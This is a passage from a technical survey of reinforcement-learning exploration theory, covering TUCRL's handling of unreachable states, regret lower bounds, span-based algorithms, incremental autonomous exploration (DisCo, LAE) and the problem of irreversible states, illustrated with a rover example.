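1. It splits the list of states in two. The visited set contains every state in which the agent has acted, plus the state where it is now. The unvisited set contains the rest.
2. It computes estimates and margins from the counts, with a separate margin for each possible next state. If the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$ a total of $N(s,a)$ times and never landed in $s'$, the largest plausible probability of that transition is
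$$\tilde p^+(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{49}{3}\cdot\frac{\ln(2SAt_k/\delta)}{\max\{1,N(s,a)-1\}}.$$
3. It checks every action in every visited state against a threshold. If
$$\max\{1,N(s,a)-1\}>\sqrt{\frac{t_k}{SA}},$$
it sets the probability that this action leads to any unvisited state to zero. It leaves the margins for transitions between visited states alone.
4. It finds the plausible MDP with the highest gain and adopts the best policy for it. If every action in every visited state has passed the threshold, it plans over the visited states only. Otherwise it plans over the whole list.
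5. It follows the policy until the agent has used some action in some state as often as in all earlier episodes together, or until the agent arrives in a state that was unvisited when the episode began.

Fruit and colleagues define the cut in terms of probability. TUCRL treats an unseen transition as impossible when its largest plausible probability is below

$$\rho_t=\frac{49}{3}\ln\!\Big(\frac{2SAt}{\delta}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{SA}{t}}.$$

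The constant and the logarithm appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel, which leaves the simple condition on visits in step 3.

In an environment with 500 states and 6 actions, $SA=3{,}000$, so the threshold at step 300,000 is $\sqrt{100}=10$. If the agent has tried an action 12 times in some state without reaching an unvisited state, then $12-1=11$ exceeds 10, and TUCRL removes the transitions from that state and action to unvisited states from its model. At step 30 million the threshold is $\sqrt{10{,}000}=100$. TUCRL now allows such transitions for any action tried 101 times or fewer in a given state, so if the count is still 12, it adds them back.

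Twelve tries are weak evidence that a transition is impossible, since a transition with a probability of 10% goes unobserved in 12 tries 28% of the time. The margin does not exclude such a transition either. At step 300,000, with $\delta=0.1$, the formula in step 2 gives a margin of about 35 for an action tried 12 times, and any margin above 1 excludes nothing. TUCRL therefore removes transitions that the data do not rule out. This relies on each transition being either impossible or fairly likely, and TUCRL limits the harm when that is wrong by restoring the transition later.

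If the agent tries each of the $SA$ state-action pairs up to $\sqrt{T/(SA)}$ times in search of new states, the search takes at most about $\sqrt{SAT}$ steps, which is the same order in $T$ as the regret that no algorithm can avoid. With a threshold that grew faster than this square root, most of the regret would come from searching for unreachable states, while a slower one would delay the discovery of rare transitions that do exist.

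The new stopping rule in step 5 makes the agent plan again as soon as it discovers a state. Under UCRL2's rule it could go on acting there with a policy based on a purely imaginary version of that state. The rule adds at most one episode for each reachable state. (The agent always takes at least one action per episode, so an episode that begins in a new state does not end immediately.)

When the rover starts from state 0 on the map without the pit, the only action it rarely takes is the move from state 1 back to 0. The list has six states and two actions, so the threshold at step one million is $\sqrt{10^6/12}\approx 289$. An episode can at most double a count, so optimism about reaching state 5 has caused at most about 580 shuttles by then. Each shuttle takes two steps away from the loop and loses half a unit of reward, so the total loss is at most about 290 units. UCRL2 loses between 20,000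 and 64,000 units on the same map. Early on, ordinary uncertainty about rewards and the visited states can cause more shuttles than this, but their number grows only logarithmically.

### The regret bound

Let $S_C$ be the number of states in the communicating set where the agent starts, $D_C$ the diameter of that set, and $\Gamma_C$ the largest number of states that one action in it can lead to. With rewards between 0 and 1, Fruit and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $T>1$,

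$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=O\!\left(D_C\sqrt{\Gamma_C S_C A T\ln\frac{SAT}{\delta}}+D_C^2S^3A\ln^2\frac{SAT}{\delta}\right).$$

Apart from the logarithm, the square-root term depends only on the part of the environment that the agent can reach. The other term covers an early phase in which the agent may lose reward at every step, and it contains $S$, the length of the whole list. Adding enough unreachable states to make the list ten times as long can make the early phase a thousand times as long. With the rover's six-state list, once the rover has seen the whole loop, the proof's main argument applies only after about 63 million steps. In practice the rover would learn much sooner, because its moves always succeed and trying each one once shows where it leads.

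TUCRL may remove transitions that really exist. If it does, the true environment is no longer among the plausible ones, and UCRL2's argument for optimism fails. The proof still works because one of two things must be true after the early phase.

If every action in every visited state has passed the threshold, the agent has already visited every state it can reach. The threshold is then so high that an unseen transition from a visited state to an unvisited one has a true probability below $1/(D_C U)$, where $U$ is the number of unvisited states. The agent's chance of leaving the visited set in one step is therefore below $1/D_C$ whatever action it takes, so leaving would take more than $D_C$ steps on average. But by the definition of the diameter, the agent can reach any state in the communicating set in at most $D_C$ steps on average, so no unvisited state belongs to that set. All the transitions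 that TUCRL removed are therefore impossible, and the true environment is still plausible.

If some action has not passed the threshold, it may lead in the model to an unvisited state that gives the maximum reward forever. The optimistic gain is then 1, at least as high as the true gain.

The remaining work is to add up the losses. Consider the last time that the agent takes a given action while its count is below the threshold. The count at the start of that episode was at most $\sqrt{T/(SA)}+1$, and the episode can at most double it. Summing over all reachable states and their actions gives at most

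$$2\sqrt{S_CAT}+2S_CA$$

such steps. In the proof each costs at most $D_C+1$ units, which keeps their total within the order of the regret bound.

For actions above the threshold, UCRL2's proof holds again because the model no longer includes transitions from them to unvisited states. The optimistic values of any two visited states can differ by at most $D_C$, whatever the values of the unvisited states. Removing transitions could lengthen the plausible routes between visited states and loosen this bound, so Fruit and colleagues widen the margins slightly to prevent this.

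### Where the agent starts

The theorem assumes that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. Many standard test problems satisfy this assumption because they reset the agent to a starting state after each attempt.

Pit 4 breaks the assumption, so the diameter of the reachable states is infinite, and so is the regret bound. TUCRL would also eventually drive the rover into the pit. The move from state 3 to state 4 starts out untried, and in some plausible model it keeps the rover in state 3 with a reward of 1 at every step. Because TUCRL is optimistic, it would try the move, and a single try would put the rover in the pit.

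A subtler problem arises if the rover's record begins at its landing site, site 6. TUCRL then counts site 6 as visited, and because it never removes transitions to visited states, the rover keeps searching for a way back, just as it would under UCRL2. On this map the designers can avoid the problem by starting the record at state 0. But an agent that does not know the map cannot tell when it has left its last transient state, and Fruit and colleagues leave the case of a transient starting state open.

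### Experiments with TUCRL

In the taxi experiment, TUCRL's regret flattened out on the full list of 500 states, while UCRL's grew linearly. TUCRL did slightly worse than UCRL on the cleaned list, and the researchers thought this was probably because its margins were looser early in the run. SCAL did better than TUCRL, but the researchers had given it a bound on the span. They averaged the results over 20 runs and shrank the margins for all three algorithms.

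The three-state environment described earlier shows how reopening transitions increases regret. With the third state unreachable, SCAL's regret appeared to grow logarithmically, while TUCRL's grew roughly as $\sqrt T$, in jumps that came further and further apart. Most of the time TUCRL planned over the two reachable states and incurred almost no regret. Whenever the threshold exceeded the count of the rarely used action, TUCRL reopened the transition to the unreachable state, and the agent spent a whole episode looking for that state. That episode roughly doubled the count, so the time $t$ then had to quadruple before the threshold exceeded the count again.

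When the third state was reachable with probability 0.005, TUCRL did better than UCRL, partly by luck. Before step $SA$ the threshold is below 1, so TUCRL rules out unvisited states, even for untried actions, and the state it ignored in this environment was a bad one.

### Why the regret keeps growing

UCRL eventually achieves logarithmic regret in a communicating MDP, and so does TUCRL, which behaves like UCRL once the agent has visited every listed state. If the list includes an unreachable state, TUCRL's regret never becomes logarithmic. Fruit and colleagues proved that, in this case, no algorithm without prior knowledge can achieve logarithmic regret and still learn in reasonable time.

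Their proof uses the environment with states $x$ and $y$. Consider two properties that a designer might want.

- **Polynomial learning time.** For every $\varepsilon>0$, the expected regret is below $T/6$ for all $T$ beyond $C_1(1/\varepsilon)^\alpha$.
- **Logarithmic regret.** If $\varepsilon=0$, the expected regret is at most $C_2(\ln T)^\beta$ for all large enough $T$.

Here $C_1$, $C_2$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. No algorithm has both properties, even if it knows $T$ and that the environment belongs to this family.

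Until the agent reaches $y$, its observations are the same for all values of $\varepsilon$. A deterministic algorithm therefore tries $b$ a fixed number of times $n$ during the first $T$ steps, as long as $y$ does not appear. (A randomised algorithm is a random choice among deterministic ones.) If $\varepsilon=0$, each try adds 1/2 to the regret, for a total of $n/2$, so logarithmic regret requires $n \le 2C_2(\ln T)^\beta$. But $n$ must still grow without limit as $T$ grows, or the agent would keep missing some reachable $y$ with a fixed probability.

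Now let $\varepsilon=1/n$. The chance that all $n$ tries fail is $(1-1/n)^n$, which exceeds 1/3 when $n$ is at least 10. An agent that never finds $y$ has a regret of at least $T/2$, so the expected regret is at least $T/6$. Polynomial learning time rules this out for every $T$ beyond $C_1n^\alpha$. But $T$ is at least $\exp\big((n/2C_2)^{1/\beta}\big)$, which is far larger than $C_1n^\alpha$ when $n$ is large, so the two properties contradict each other.

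The numbers for a run of a million steps show the trade-off:

| Tries of $b$ | Regret if $y$ is unreachable | Chance of missing $y$ if $\varepsilon=1/1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.005% |

A learner that misses $y$ loses at least 500,000 units. With $S=A=2$, TUCRL's threshold at step one million is 500, so the search for $y$ takes roughly 500 to 1,000 tries.

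SCAL achieves logarithmic regret when $y$ is unreachable because it uses its span bound to decide which transitions to disregard. With a bound of $H$, it learns in polynomial time only if $\varepsilon$ is at least $1/H$, so its guarantee doesn't cover rarer transitions. Fruit and colleagues argue that a learner should prefer the polynomial guarantee, since logarithmic regret is of little use if it begins only after an exponentially long wait. That seems right for a designer who knows nothing about the environment, but one who is confident that no rare transition leads anywhere good has less reason to search for such transitions.

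### Doing as well without a span bound

TUCRL's guarantee depends on the diameter of the reachable part, which can be much larger than the span. In 2018, Fruit and colleagues asked whether an algorithm without prior knowledge could achieve regret that depends on the span. The flaw in REGAL.D led them to suspect that this might be impossible.

*Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (Zhang and Ji, 2019) took a step towards an answer with EBF, an algorithm that learns about the bias from the order in which the agent visits states. If the agent acts optimally on the way from $s$ to $s'$, its total reward minus the gain for each step is on average $h^*(s)-h^*(s')$. On its best loop, the rover takes three steps from 0 to 3 and earns nothing, so the estimate is $0-3\times 1/4=-3/4$, which equals the difference between the two biases. EBF uses such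 estimates to narrow the set of plausible models. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret is of order $\sqrt{HSAT}$, where $H$ is an upper bound on the span, and this matches the known lower bound. But the designer has to supply $H$, and nobody had an efficient way to solve the algorithm's optimisation problem.

*Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) removed both requirements. Its algorithm, PMEVI-DT, estimates bias differences from the data much as EBF does, then runs a modified version of extended value iteration. After each round, it projects the values onto those that fit the bias estimates. It also limits how far an optimistic choice of transition probabilities can raise an action's value above the empirical average.

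PMEVI-DT replaces the designer's span bound with a cap of $T^{1/5}$, where $T$ is the planned length of the run. In a run of a million steps, no state can look more than about 16 units better than any other. The lure of state 5 then fades as the margins shrink, as it does under SCAL. The guarantee requires the true span $c$ to be at most $T^{1/5}$, which means a run of at least 100,000 steps for a span of 10 and at least 10 billion for a span of 100. For such runs in weakly communicating MDPs, the regret is, up to logarithms, of order

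$$\sqrt{cSAT}+c\,S^{5/2}A^{3/2}T^{9/20}.$$

So the answer to the 2018 question is yes. But the powers 1/2 and 9/20 are so close that the square-root term dominates only after an enormous number of steps. In 2026, Zamir and colleagues shortened the long wait of PMEVI-DT, the earlier tractable algorithm.

PMEVI-DT does not need to learn the span, which matters because doing so can take arbitrarily many samples. Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann (2024), in *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge*, proved that the number of samples needed for a tight upper bound on the span cannot be bounded using only $S$, $A$, the span and the required accuracy. This holds even with a simulator that lets the agent try any action in any state.

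The hard case has three states, two actions and a reward $R$ close to 1/2. If $R$ is below 1/2, the best policy settles in a state that is easy to reach, and the span is 1/2. If $R$ is above 1/2, the best policy goes to a state that takes about $1/p$ steps to reach, and the span is $R(1+p)/p$. With $p=0.001$, moving $R$ from 0.499 to 0.501 raises the span from 0.5 to about 500. Telling these two values of $R$ apart takes on the order of a million noisy samples, and the gap between the values can be made arbitrarily small. The choice of policy matters much less for regret, because the two policies have almost the same gain.

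Tuynman and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating the diameter to within a factor of four from a limited number of samples. This gives a near-optimal method for finding a good policy with a simulator, but only in communicating MDPs. If the list of states includes state 5, the diameter is infinite.

They also proved that an agent without a simulator cannot always find a near-optimal policy in a number of steps polynomial in the span. A simple case suggests why. Suppose that each attempt to enter a room succeeds with a small probability $p$, and that the room has two doors inside, one leading straight out and the other leading back into the room. The span is small because leaving takes one step. But the policy must be good from every state, so the agent has to enter the room to learn which door to use, which takes about $1/p$ steps. An agent that seeks only low regret can ignore the room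 unless the agent is likely to end up inside.

### Constraints and environments with several regions

An agent may also have to satisfy a constraint, such as a minimum average battery charge. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (a CMDP is an MDP with such a constraint) gives an algorithm for weakly communicating environments whose rewards and transitions depend linearly on given features. Its regret and total constraint violation both grow as $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, improving on the best earlier bound for this setting, $T^{3/4}$.

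The algorithm divides the run into $T^{2/3}$ stretches of $T^{1/3}$ steps, so a run of a million steps has 10,000 stretches of 100. Planning one stretch at a time causes a loss related to the span in each stretch, which gives the exponent 2/3. Within a stretch, the algorithm limits how far each state's value can exceed that of the worst state, as SCAL does, and adds a penalty for violating the constraint. The penalty rises after a stretch with too much violation and falls after one with less violation than allowed.

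To justify this, the researchers proved strong duality for weakly communicating CMDPs with finitely many states and actions. This means that, with the right weight on violations, the best achievable average of reward minus weighted violations equals the best average reward under the constraint. The result is not obvious, because a best policy may not exist. Suppose a rover earns a reward of 1 per step at a research site and must spend at least 40% of its steps at a charging site, and steps spent travelling between them count toward neither. As the rover changes sites less often, it wastes fewer steps and its average reward approaches 0.6, but if it never changes sites, it stays where it started. The algorithm's regret bound assumes that a best policy exists and has the same gain from every state, and that the designer knows the spans and how much room the constraint leaves.

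The designer therefore needs prior knowledge that TUCRL did not require. The constraint also applies only to the long-run average, so the agent may violate it badly for a while, as long as the total violation grows slowly enough. The researchers leave open whether an efficient algorithm can reach $\sqrt T$, and whether strong duality holds in multichain environments, where there may be no single policy that keeps returning to all the states that matter.

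In a multichain environment with pits, no online algorithm can guarantee low regret, since the agent may get trapped in a region with low rewards. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, therefore gave the agent a simulator and asked how many samples it needs to find a policy whose gain is within $\varepsilon$ of the best from every state. The answer, up to constants and logarithms, is

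$$\frac{SA\,(B+H)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $H$ is the span and $B$ is the longest expected time that any deterministic policy spends in transient states before it settles into a recurring set. On the rover's full map $B$ is 5, the number of steps from the landing site into the pit.

The span alone does not determine how many samples the agent needs. Suppose the rover has two routes home from state 3, one of which has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a slide into the pit. The best policy uses the safe route, and the span is still 1. A rover that always uses the risky route survives for about 1,000 laps of four steps each, so $B$ rises to about 4,000. The agent needs thousands of samples to distinguish the routes, because both usually lead home.

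Yu and Heidt learn in multichain environments without a simulator of this kind, but they need the graph of possible transitions. Their basic algorithm first uses the graph to find the regions where an agent can stay indefinitely, and it removes the actions that might lead out of each region. On the rover's map, states 0 to 3 form one such region once the algorithm removes the move from 3 to 4, and the pit forms another. The algorithm then learns the best gain within each region separately. At the same time, it learns whether the agent should stay in a region or leave it, and by which action. For the loop, it compares a gain of 1/4 with the pit's gain of 0 and decides that the agent should stay.

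Yu and Heidt prove that the estimated gains converge to the best possible ones with probability one and that the policies achieve the best gain after a finite time, but they give no regret bound. The data may have to come from several runs or several agents, because a single run may never visit every region. In principle an agent could learn the graph by exploring, but they leave this to future work. On the rover's map, the rover could discover the transition from 3 to 4 by exploring only if it drove into the pit.

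## Finding the states that lie within a given number of steps

TUCRL discovers reachable states only as a by-product of looking for reward. In *Autonomous Exploration For Navigating In MDPs*, Lim and Auer (2012) studied discovery without any reward. Their agent starts in a state $s_0$ and must find the states it can reach within a given number $L$ of steps on average, and learn a policy for reaching each one. They called this autonomous exploration and judged an algorithm by how many steps it uses.

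The agent also has a reset action, which takes it from any state back to $s_0$ in one step. In the rover example, the pit is back on the map, and a crane can lift the rover from anywhere to state 0, where it now starts.

A state $s$ is $L$-controllable if some policy reaches it in at most $L$ steps on average:

$$\min_\pi\,\mathbb E\big[T(s\mid\pi,s_0)\big]\le L.$$

Controllability is stricter than reachability, since a state that the agent enters only once in a billion tries still counts as reachable. For the rover, states 0 to 3 are 3-controllable, and the pit is 4-controllable because driving there takes four steps.

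### Why the plain task can take exponentially long

Finding every $L$-controllable state sounds like the natural goal, but some of them lie behind states that the agent cannot visit at will. Here is a small example with a budget of $L=3$:

```
0 → a, b, c or d      (one action, probability 1/4 each)
a, b, c, d → g        (one of two actions; the other leads back to 0)
```

The rover reaches site g in two steps wherever it lands, if it knows which action to take there. It lands at site a on only one try in four, and each failed try takes two steps, one to drive and one to reset, so reaching site a takes 3 × 2 + 1 = 7 steps on average. The target is within the budget, but none of the sites on the way to it are.

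With four sites, the rover soon learns the right action at each. With a million, g is still two steps away, but the rover keeps landing at sites it has never seen. If it guesses, it succeeds half the time and needs four steps on average to reach g. It must know the right action at about 21% of the sites to bring the average down to 3.3, which is 10% over the three-step limit, and learning those actions takes about 240,000 trips.

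Even if every action leads to at most two states, 20 random forks in a row can scatter the rover across about a million sites, and g is then 21 steps from the start. Each further fork adds one step to the budget and doubles the number of sites. Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Sample Complexity for Incremental Autonomous Exploration in MDPs*, cite Lim and Auer's proof that the search can take a number of steps exponential in $L$, or in the number of $L$-controllable states.

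### Counting only states reached through other counted states

Lim and Auer address this problem by requiring the agent to find only the incrementally controllable states, those it can reach within $L$ steps on average while passing only through other incrementally controllable states. If it lands in any other state, it must reset immediately.

The original definition is in terms of orderings of the states. Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2023), in *Layered State Discovery for Incremental Autonomous Exploration*, gave an equivalent one that builds the set in layers. Start with $\mathcal K_1=\{s_0\}$, and let

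$$\mathcal K_{j+1}=\Big\{s:\ \min_{\pi\in\Pi(\mathcal K_j)}\mathbb E\big[T(s\mid\pi,s_0)\big]\le L\Big\},$$

where $\Pi(\mathcal K_j)$ contains the policies that reset whenever they are outside $\mathcal K_j$. The sets only ever grow, and they stop growing after at most as many rounds as there are incrementally controllable states. That number is finite even if the environment has infinitely many states.

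On the rover's map with $L=3$, the layers are {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2} and {0, 1, 2, 3}, and the last one repeats. In the example with site g, the construction stays at {0} because each of the sites a to d takes seven steps to reach.

This makes the task feasible because the agent can return to every state along the way in about $L$ steps, and so can practise there as often as it needs to. But it may miss a state two steps from home. Increasing $L$ to 7 lets the agent find g, since the first expansion then adds sites a to d and the next adds g. With a million sites, though, finding g would require an $L$ of about two million, so the difficulty now lies in how large $L$ must be.

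### DisCo, round by round

Tarbouriech and colleagues' DisCo algorithm (for "Discover and Control") keeps a set of known states, each with a policy that reaches it in at most $L+\varepsilon$ steps on average, and a set of candidates that the agent has seen but cannot yet reach reliably. At first only $s_0$ is known.

1. The agent travels to each known state and tries every action there until it has $n$ samples of each. Any state it lands in that is not known becomes a candidate.
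2. The algorithm sets aside every candidate that no action in a known state leads to with an estimated probability of at least $(1-\varepsilon/2)/L$. An agent whose chance of arriving is below $1/L$ at every step needs more than $L$ steps on average. If no candidates are left, the algorithm stops.
3. For each remaining candidate, it computes an optimistic travel time, the shortest that the confidence margins allow for a policy that resets outside the known states.
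4. It picks the candidate with the shortest optimistic time. If that time exceeds $L$, the algorithm stops. Otherwise the candidate becomes known, along with its policy, and a new round begins.

After stopping, DisCo recomputes the policies for all the known states, since a state found late may open a shortcut to one found early.

On the rover's map, with $L=3$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the run looks like this:

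| Round | Known states | Candidate | Optimistic time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | about 1 | becomes known |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 2 | about 2 | becomes known |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 3 | about 3 | becomes known |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4 | about 4 | over budget, stop |

In the example with site g, DisCo would stop at step 2 of round 1, because the estimated chance of landing at any one site is about 0.25, below the cut-off of 0.317.

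The test in step 4 relies on the number of samples. If the agent has tried each action in the known set $\mathcal K$ at least $n$ times, the true travel time of a policy and its optimistic estimate differ by at most an amount of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{L^4\,\Gamma}{n}}+\frac{L^2\,|\mathcal K|}{n},$$

up to logarithms, where $\Gamma$ is the largest number of known states that one action can lead to. DisCo chooses $n$ so that this is at most $\varepsilon/2$, and the planning step adds at most another $\varepsilon/2$. A candidate with an optimistic time of at most $L$ therefore has a true time of at most $L+\varepsilon$. Conversely, if the best optimistic time is above $L$, no remaining state can be within budget, so with high probability the agent has missed nothing.

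State 5 never becomes a candidate because the rover never lands there. UCRL2 is optimistic about every state on the list, while DisCo is optimistic only about routes to states that the agent has already seen. The formula for $n$ still depends on the length of the list, but only through a logarithm. With two driving actions, a reset and $\delta=0.1$, the rover needs about 3,100 samples of each action in round 4 if the list has seven states, and about 4,000 if it has 70. Both figures leave out a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

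After exploration ends, the agent can reuse DisCo's model to plan a route to any incrementally controllable state, for any step costs between $c_{\min}$ and 1, without exploring further. The route is within $\varepsilon/c_{\min}$ of optimal.

### How many steps the search takes

Lim and Auer's algorithm, UcbExplore, also alternates between discovering states and testing policies. It tests each policy over a fixed horizon of about $L+L^2/\varepsilon$ steps, or 93 steps for $L=3$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, which adds a factor of $1/\varepsilon$ to its sample complexity. In 2020, Tarbouriech and colleagues compared UcbExplore with DisCo on a confusing chain of states with $L=4.5$, averaging over 50 runs. DisCo found the incrementally controllable states sooner at every accuracy they tried, and its lead grew as $\varepsilon$ shrank.

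Later algorithms reduced the dependence on $L$. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Autonomous Exploration and Multi-Goal Stochastic Shortest Path* (Cai, Ma and Du, 2022) introduces Value-Aware Autonomous Exploration, which runs DisCo first and then uses estimated travel times to direct further exploration, so that actions with predictable results need fewer samples. The paper also proves the first lower bound for the problem. Chen and colleagues' Layered Autonomous Exploration (LAE) finds the set one layer at a time. It runs each promising policy repeatedly, accepts the policy's target only if the average travel time is close to the prediction, and merges a new layer into the known set once no further candidate appears reachable within $L$ steps.

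The table puts them in one notation, where $\varepsilon$ is now a relative error, so 0.1 means 10%. $S_L$ is the number of incrementally controllable states for budget $L$, and $A$ is the number of actions. The entries leave out logarithms and terms that matter only when $\varepsilon$ is large. The last column gives the guaranteed travel time to a state whose shortest travel time within the incrementally controllable set is $d$.

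| Algorithm | Steps needed | Guaranteed travel time |
|---|---|---|
| UcbExplore (2012) | $L^3S_{(1+\varepsilon)L}A/\varepsilon^3$ | $(1+\varepsilon)L$ |
| DisCo (2020) | $L^3S_{(1+\varepsilon)L}\Gamma A/\varepsilon^2$ | $d+\varepsilon L$ |
| Value-Aware Autonomous Exploration (2022) | $L\,S_{2L}A/\varepsilon^2$ | $d+\varepsilon L$ |
| LAE (2023) | $L\,S_{(1+\varepsilon)L}\Gamma A/\varepsilon^2$ | $(1+\varepsilon)d$ |
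| LAE, well-separated layers | $L\,S_LA/\varepsilon^2$ | $(1+\varepsilon)d$ |
| Lower bound (2022) | $L\,S_LA/\varepsilon^2$ | $(1+\varepsilon)L$ |

For the first row, Cai and colleagues give UcbExplore a factor of $S^2$, while Chen and colleagues give $S\Gamma$. The entry above follows *Autonomous Exploration for Navigating in MDPs Using Blackbox RL Algorithms* (Gajane, Auer and Ortner, 2023), because Auer also co-wrote the original paper on UcbExplore, and Tarbouriech and colleagues agree with the entry.

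The guarantees in the last column differ most for nearby states. With $L=100$ and a tolerance of 10%, UcbExplore may return a policy that takes 110 steps to reach a state one step away. DisCo's policy takes at most 11 steps, and LAE's at most 1.1.

Whether Value-Aware Autonomous Exploration is close to optimal depends on how fast the number of states grows with the budget. On an open plain, doubling the radius roughly quadruples the number of sites, so using $S_{2L}$ increases the bound by only a constant factor. The increase is much larger in a branching cave where each chamber has two exits leading deeper. With $L=20$ and a 10% tolerance, the bound for LAE uses the roughly 8 million chambers within 22 steps, while the bound for Value-Aware Autonomous Exploration uses the roughly 2 trillion within 40.

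For small enough $\varepsilon$, LAE matches the lower bound if every state outside the next layer takes more than $(1+\varepsilon)L$ steps to reach. The rover's map meets this condition at $\varepsilon=0.1$, where the limit is 3.3 steps and the pit takes 4 to reach, but not at $\varepsilon=0.4$, where the limit is 4.2. Without the condition, LAE's bound has an extra factor of $\Gamma$, and no algorithm in the table is known to match the lower bound in every environment.

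LAE can also work without a bound on the length of the list, so it can handle infinitely many states. Lim and Auer tried to do this in 2012, but their analysis contained a technical error that disappears only if the number of states is finite.

Gajane and colleagues' method, Meta-Explore, runs any learner with sublinear regret on a small model that contains the known states, one target, and one extra state for all the others, where only the reset is available. The agent receives a penalty of 1 for each step until it reaches the target, so low regret means short trips. With UCRL2 as the learner, the bound is $S^4A^3L^3/\varepsilon^4$, far worse than the specialised algorithms achieve. The result still confirms that a low-regret learner has to explore well enough to navigate the environment.

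### What happens without the reset

All of these results assume the reset. Gajane and colleagues explain that without it a learner could wander off or get stuck. Cai and colleagues add that the agent has to go back to the start after each trip so that it can practise the next one. On the rover's loop, a learned way home might serve that purpose, since states 1, 2 and 3 are at most two steps from state 0, but there is no way home from the pit.

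In round 4, DisCo makes the rover try every action in state 3 about 3,100 times, including the move into the pit. The pit is not a target when $L=3$, but it is when $L=4$, and DisCo then returns a near-shortest policy for driving into it. With the crane, each fall uses one step, and the theorem bounds only the number of steps. Without the crane, the first fall would end the run, so none of these guarantees apply to a map with a pit the rover cannot leave.

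Some practical methods replace the reset with a second policy that learns to bring the agent back. *REVERSAL-BENCH* tests two of them, Leave No Trace and R3L, in a simulated task where a robot has to pass a sink that pulls it inwards. When the pull was stronger than the robot's motors and the sink was at its largest, nearly all runs ended with the robot trapped. With the same layout but a pull weak enough to escape, no runs ended that way. The robot was therefore trapped because it had no way back, which more practice could not have changed. In a second simulation, a robot arm pushed objects towards targets that were moved closer and closer to a table's edge. Without resets, the share of runs that ended with the object irretrievably on the floor rose from 10% to 95%, while with resets it stayed at zero.

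No theorem that removes the reset from Lim and Auer's problem seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, though some work has tried to make resets rarer. The method in *Robust and Scalable Autonomous Reinforcement Learning in Irreversible Environments* (Lee, 2025) detects irreversible states from how the agent behaves in them, without task-specific knowledge. In Lee's experiments, it did better than earlier methods with fewer manual resets, but still needed some.

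*Learning to Undo* (2025) combines an estimate of reversibility with a rollback operation that undoes bad moves. In two small test environments, it cut catastrophic failures and illegal actions by over 99% compared with Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, and most of the benefit came from the rollback. But rollback is a kind of reset, and the paper leaves real-world equivalents to future work. In the *REVERSAL-BENCH* tests, the method also got trapped more often as the environment became less reversible.

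*An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration* (2025) assumes that traps exist and studies how an agent should use a limited number of steps to learn the transition probabilities. One of its environments is a five-by-five maze with three trapping states. The agent has to plan because traps and transient states restrict what it can learn afterwards, and the best policy may avoid certain states only at certain times. For instance, a rover with 100 steps left loses almost nothing by testing a slope that may be a trap on the last step, but if it tests the slope first and falls, it learns nothing about the rest of the map.

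## States that can be entered but not left

Once the rover enters the pit, it cannot get out without a crane. No exploration strategy solves this problem in general, because if nothing distinguishes a ruinous action from a good one beforehand, every agent does badly in at least one environment.

### Heaven or Hell

The proof uses only three states. The agent starts in a state with two actions. One leads to Heaven, where the reward is 1 per step, and the other leads to Hell, where the reward is 0. The agent cannot leave either state. In environment A, action 1 leads to Heaven, and in environment B it leads to Hell. The agent knows everything except which environment it is in.

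Before its first action, the agent has seen nothing that differs between A and B, so it takes action 1 with the same probability $q$ in both. Its expected regret over $T$ steps is

$$\mathrm{Regret}_A(T)=(1-q)\,T,\qquad \mathrm{Regret}_B(T)=q\,T.$$

The two add up to $T$, so the larger is at least $T/2$ for any algorithm, and tossing a coin achieves exactly that. After one step the agent knows which environment it is in, but it can no longer use the information. With ten actions, only one of which leads to Heaven, the same argument gives a lower bound of $9T/10$.

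*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* gives an early version of the example, in which an agent's first output fixes all its later rewards. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, prove the bound for every policy, including history-dependent ones. They attribute the failure to the agent visiting the fork only once. In the earlier example with states $x$ and $y$, the agent could try the uncertain action any number of times.

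An agent that can put off the choice does better, but its regret is still linear. Suppose the rover has never made the move from state 3 to state 4, and state 4 is either the pit or a rich deposit that pays 1 per step forever. If it is a deposit, each step on the loop loses 3/4 of a unit. If it is the pit, each step in the pit loses 1/4. The rover's observations are the same in both cases until it makes the move. If it first spends a fraction $f$ of the run on the loop, on average, its regret is about $3fT/4$ with a deposit and $(1-f)T/4$ with a pit. The worst-case regret is smallest at $f=1/4$, where it is $3T/16$, or about 188 units in 1,000 steps. An optimistic rover makes the move at once and risks a regret of $T/4$, while one that never makes it risks $3T/4$.

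### Ways out

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) sorts the assumptions that researchers use to avoid this problem into three groups: that all errors are recoverable, that the agent has prior knowledge, or that the agent can get help. A designer can also accept a limited chance of failure.

The most common choice is to assume that errors are recoverable, either because the agent can be reset or because the environment is communicating. Wang and Si prove that if every candidate environment is weakly communicating, a single policy can achieve sublinear expected regret in all of them. Their construction runs an existing learner in epochs of doubling length and discards the data after each one. If the learner fails with probability 1% in an epoch of 10,000 steps, the failure adds at most 100 units to the expected regret.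 This works only because the learner can recover in the next epoch, which it could not do after entering a state it cannot leave.

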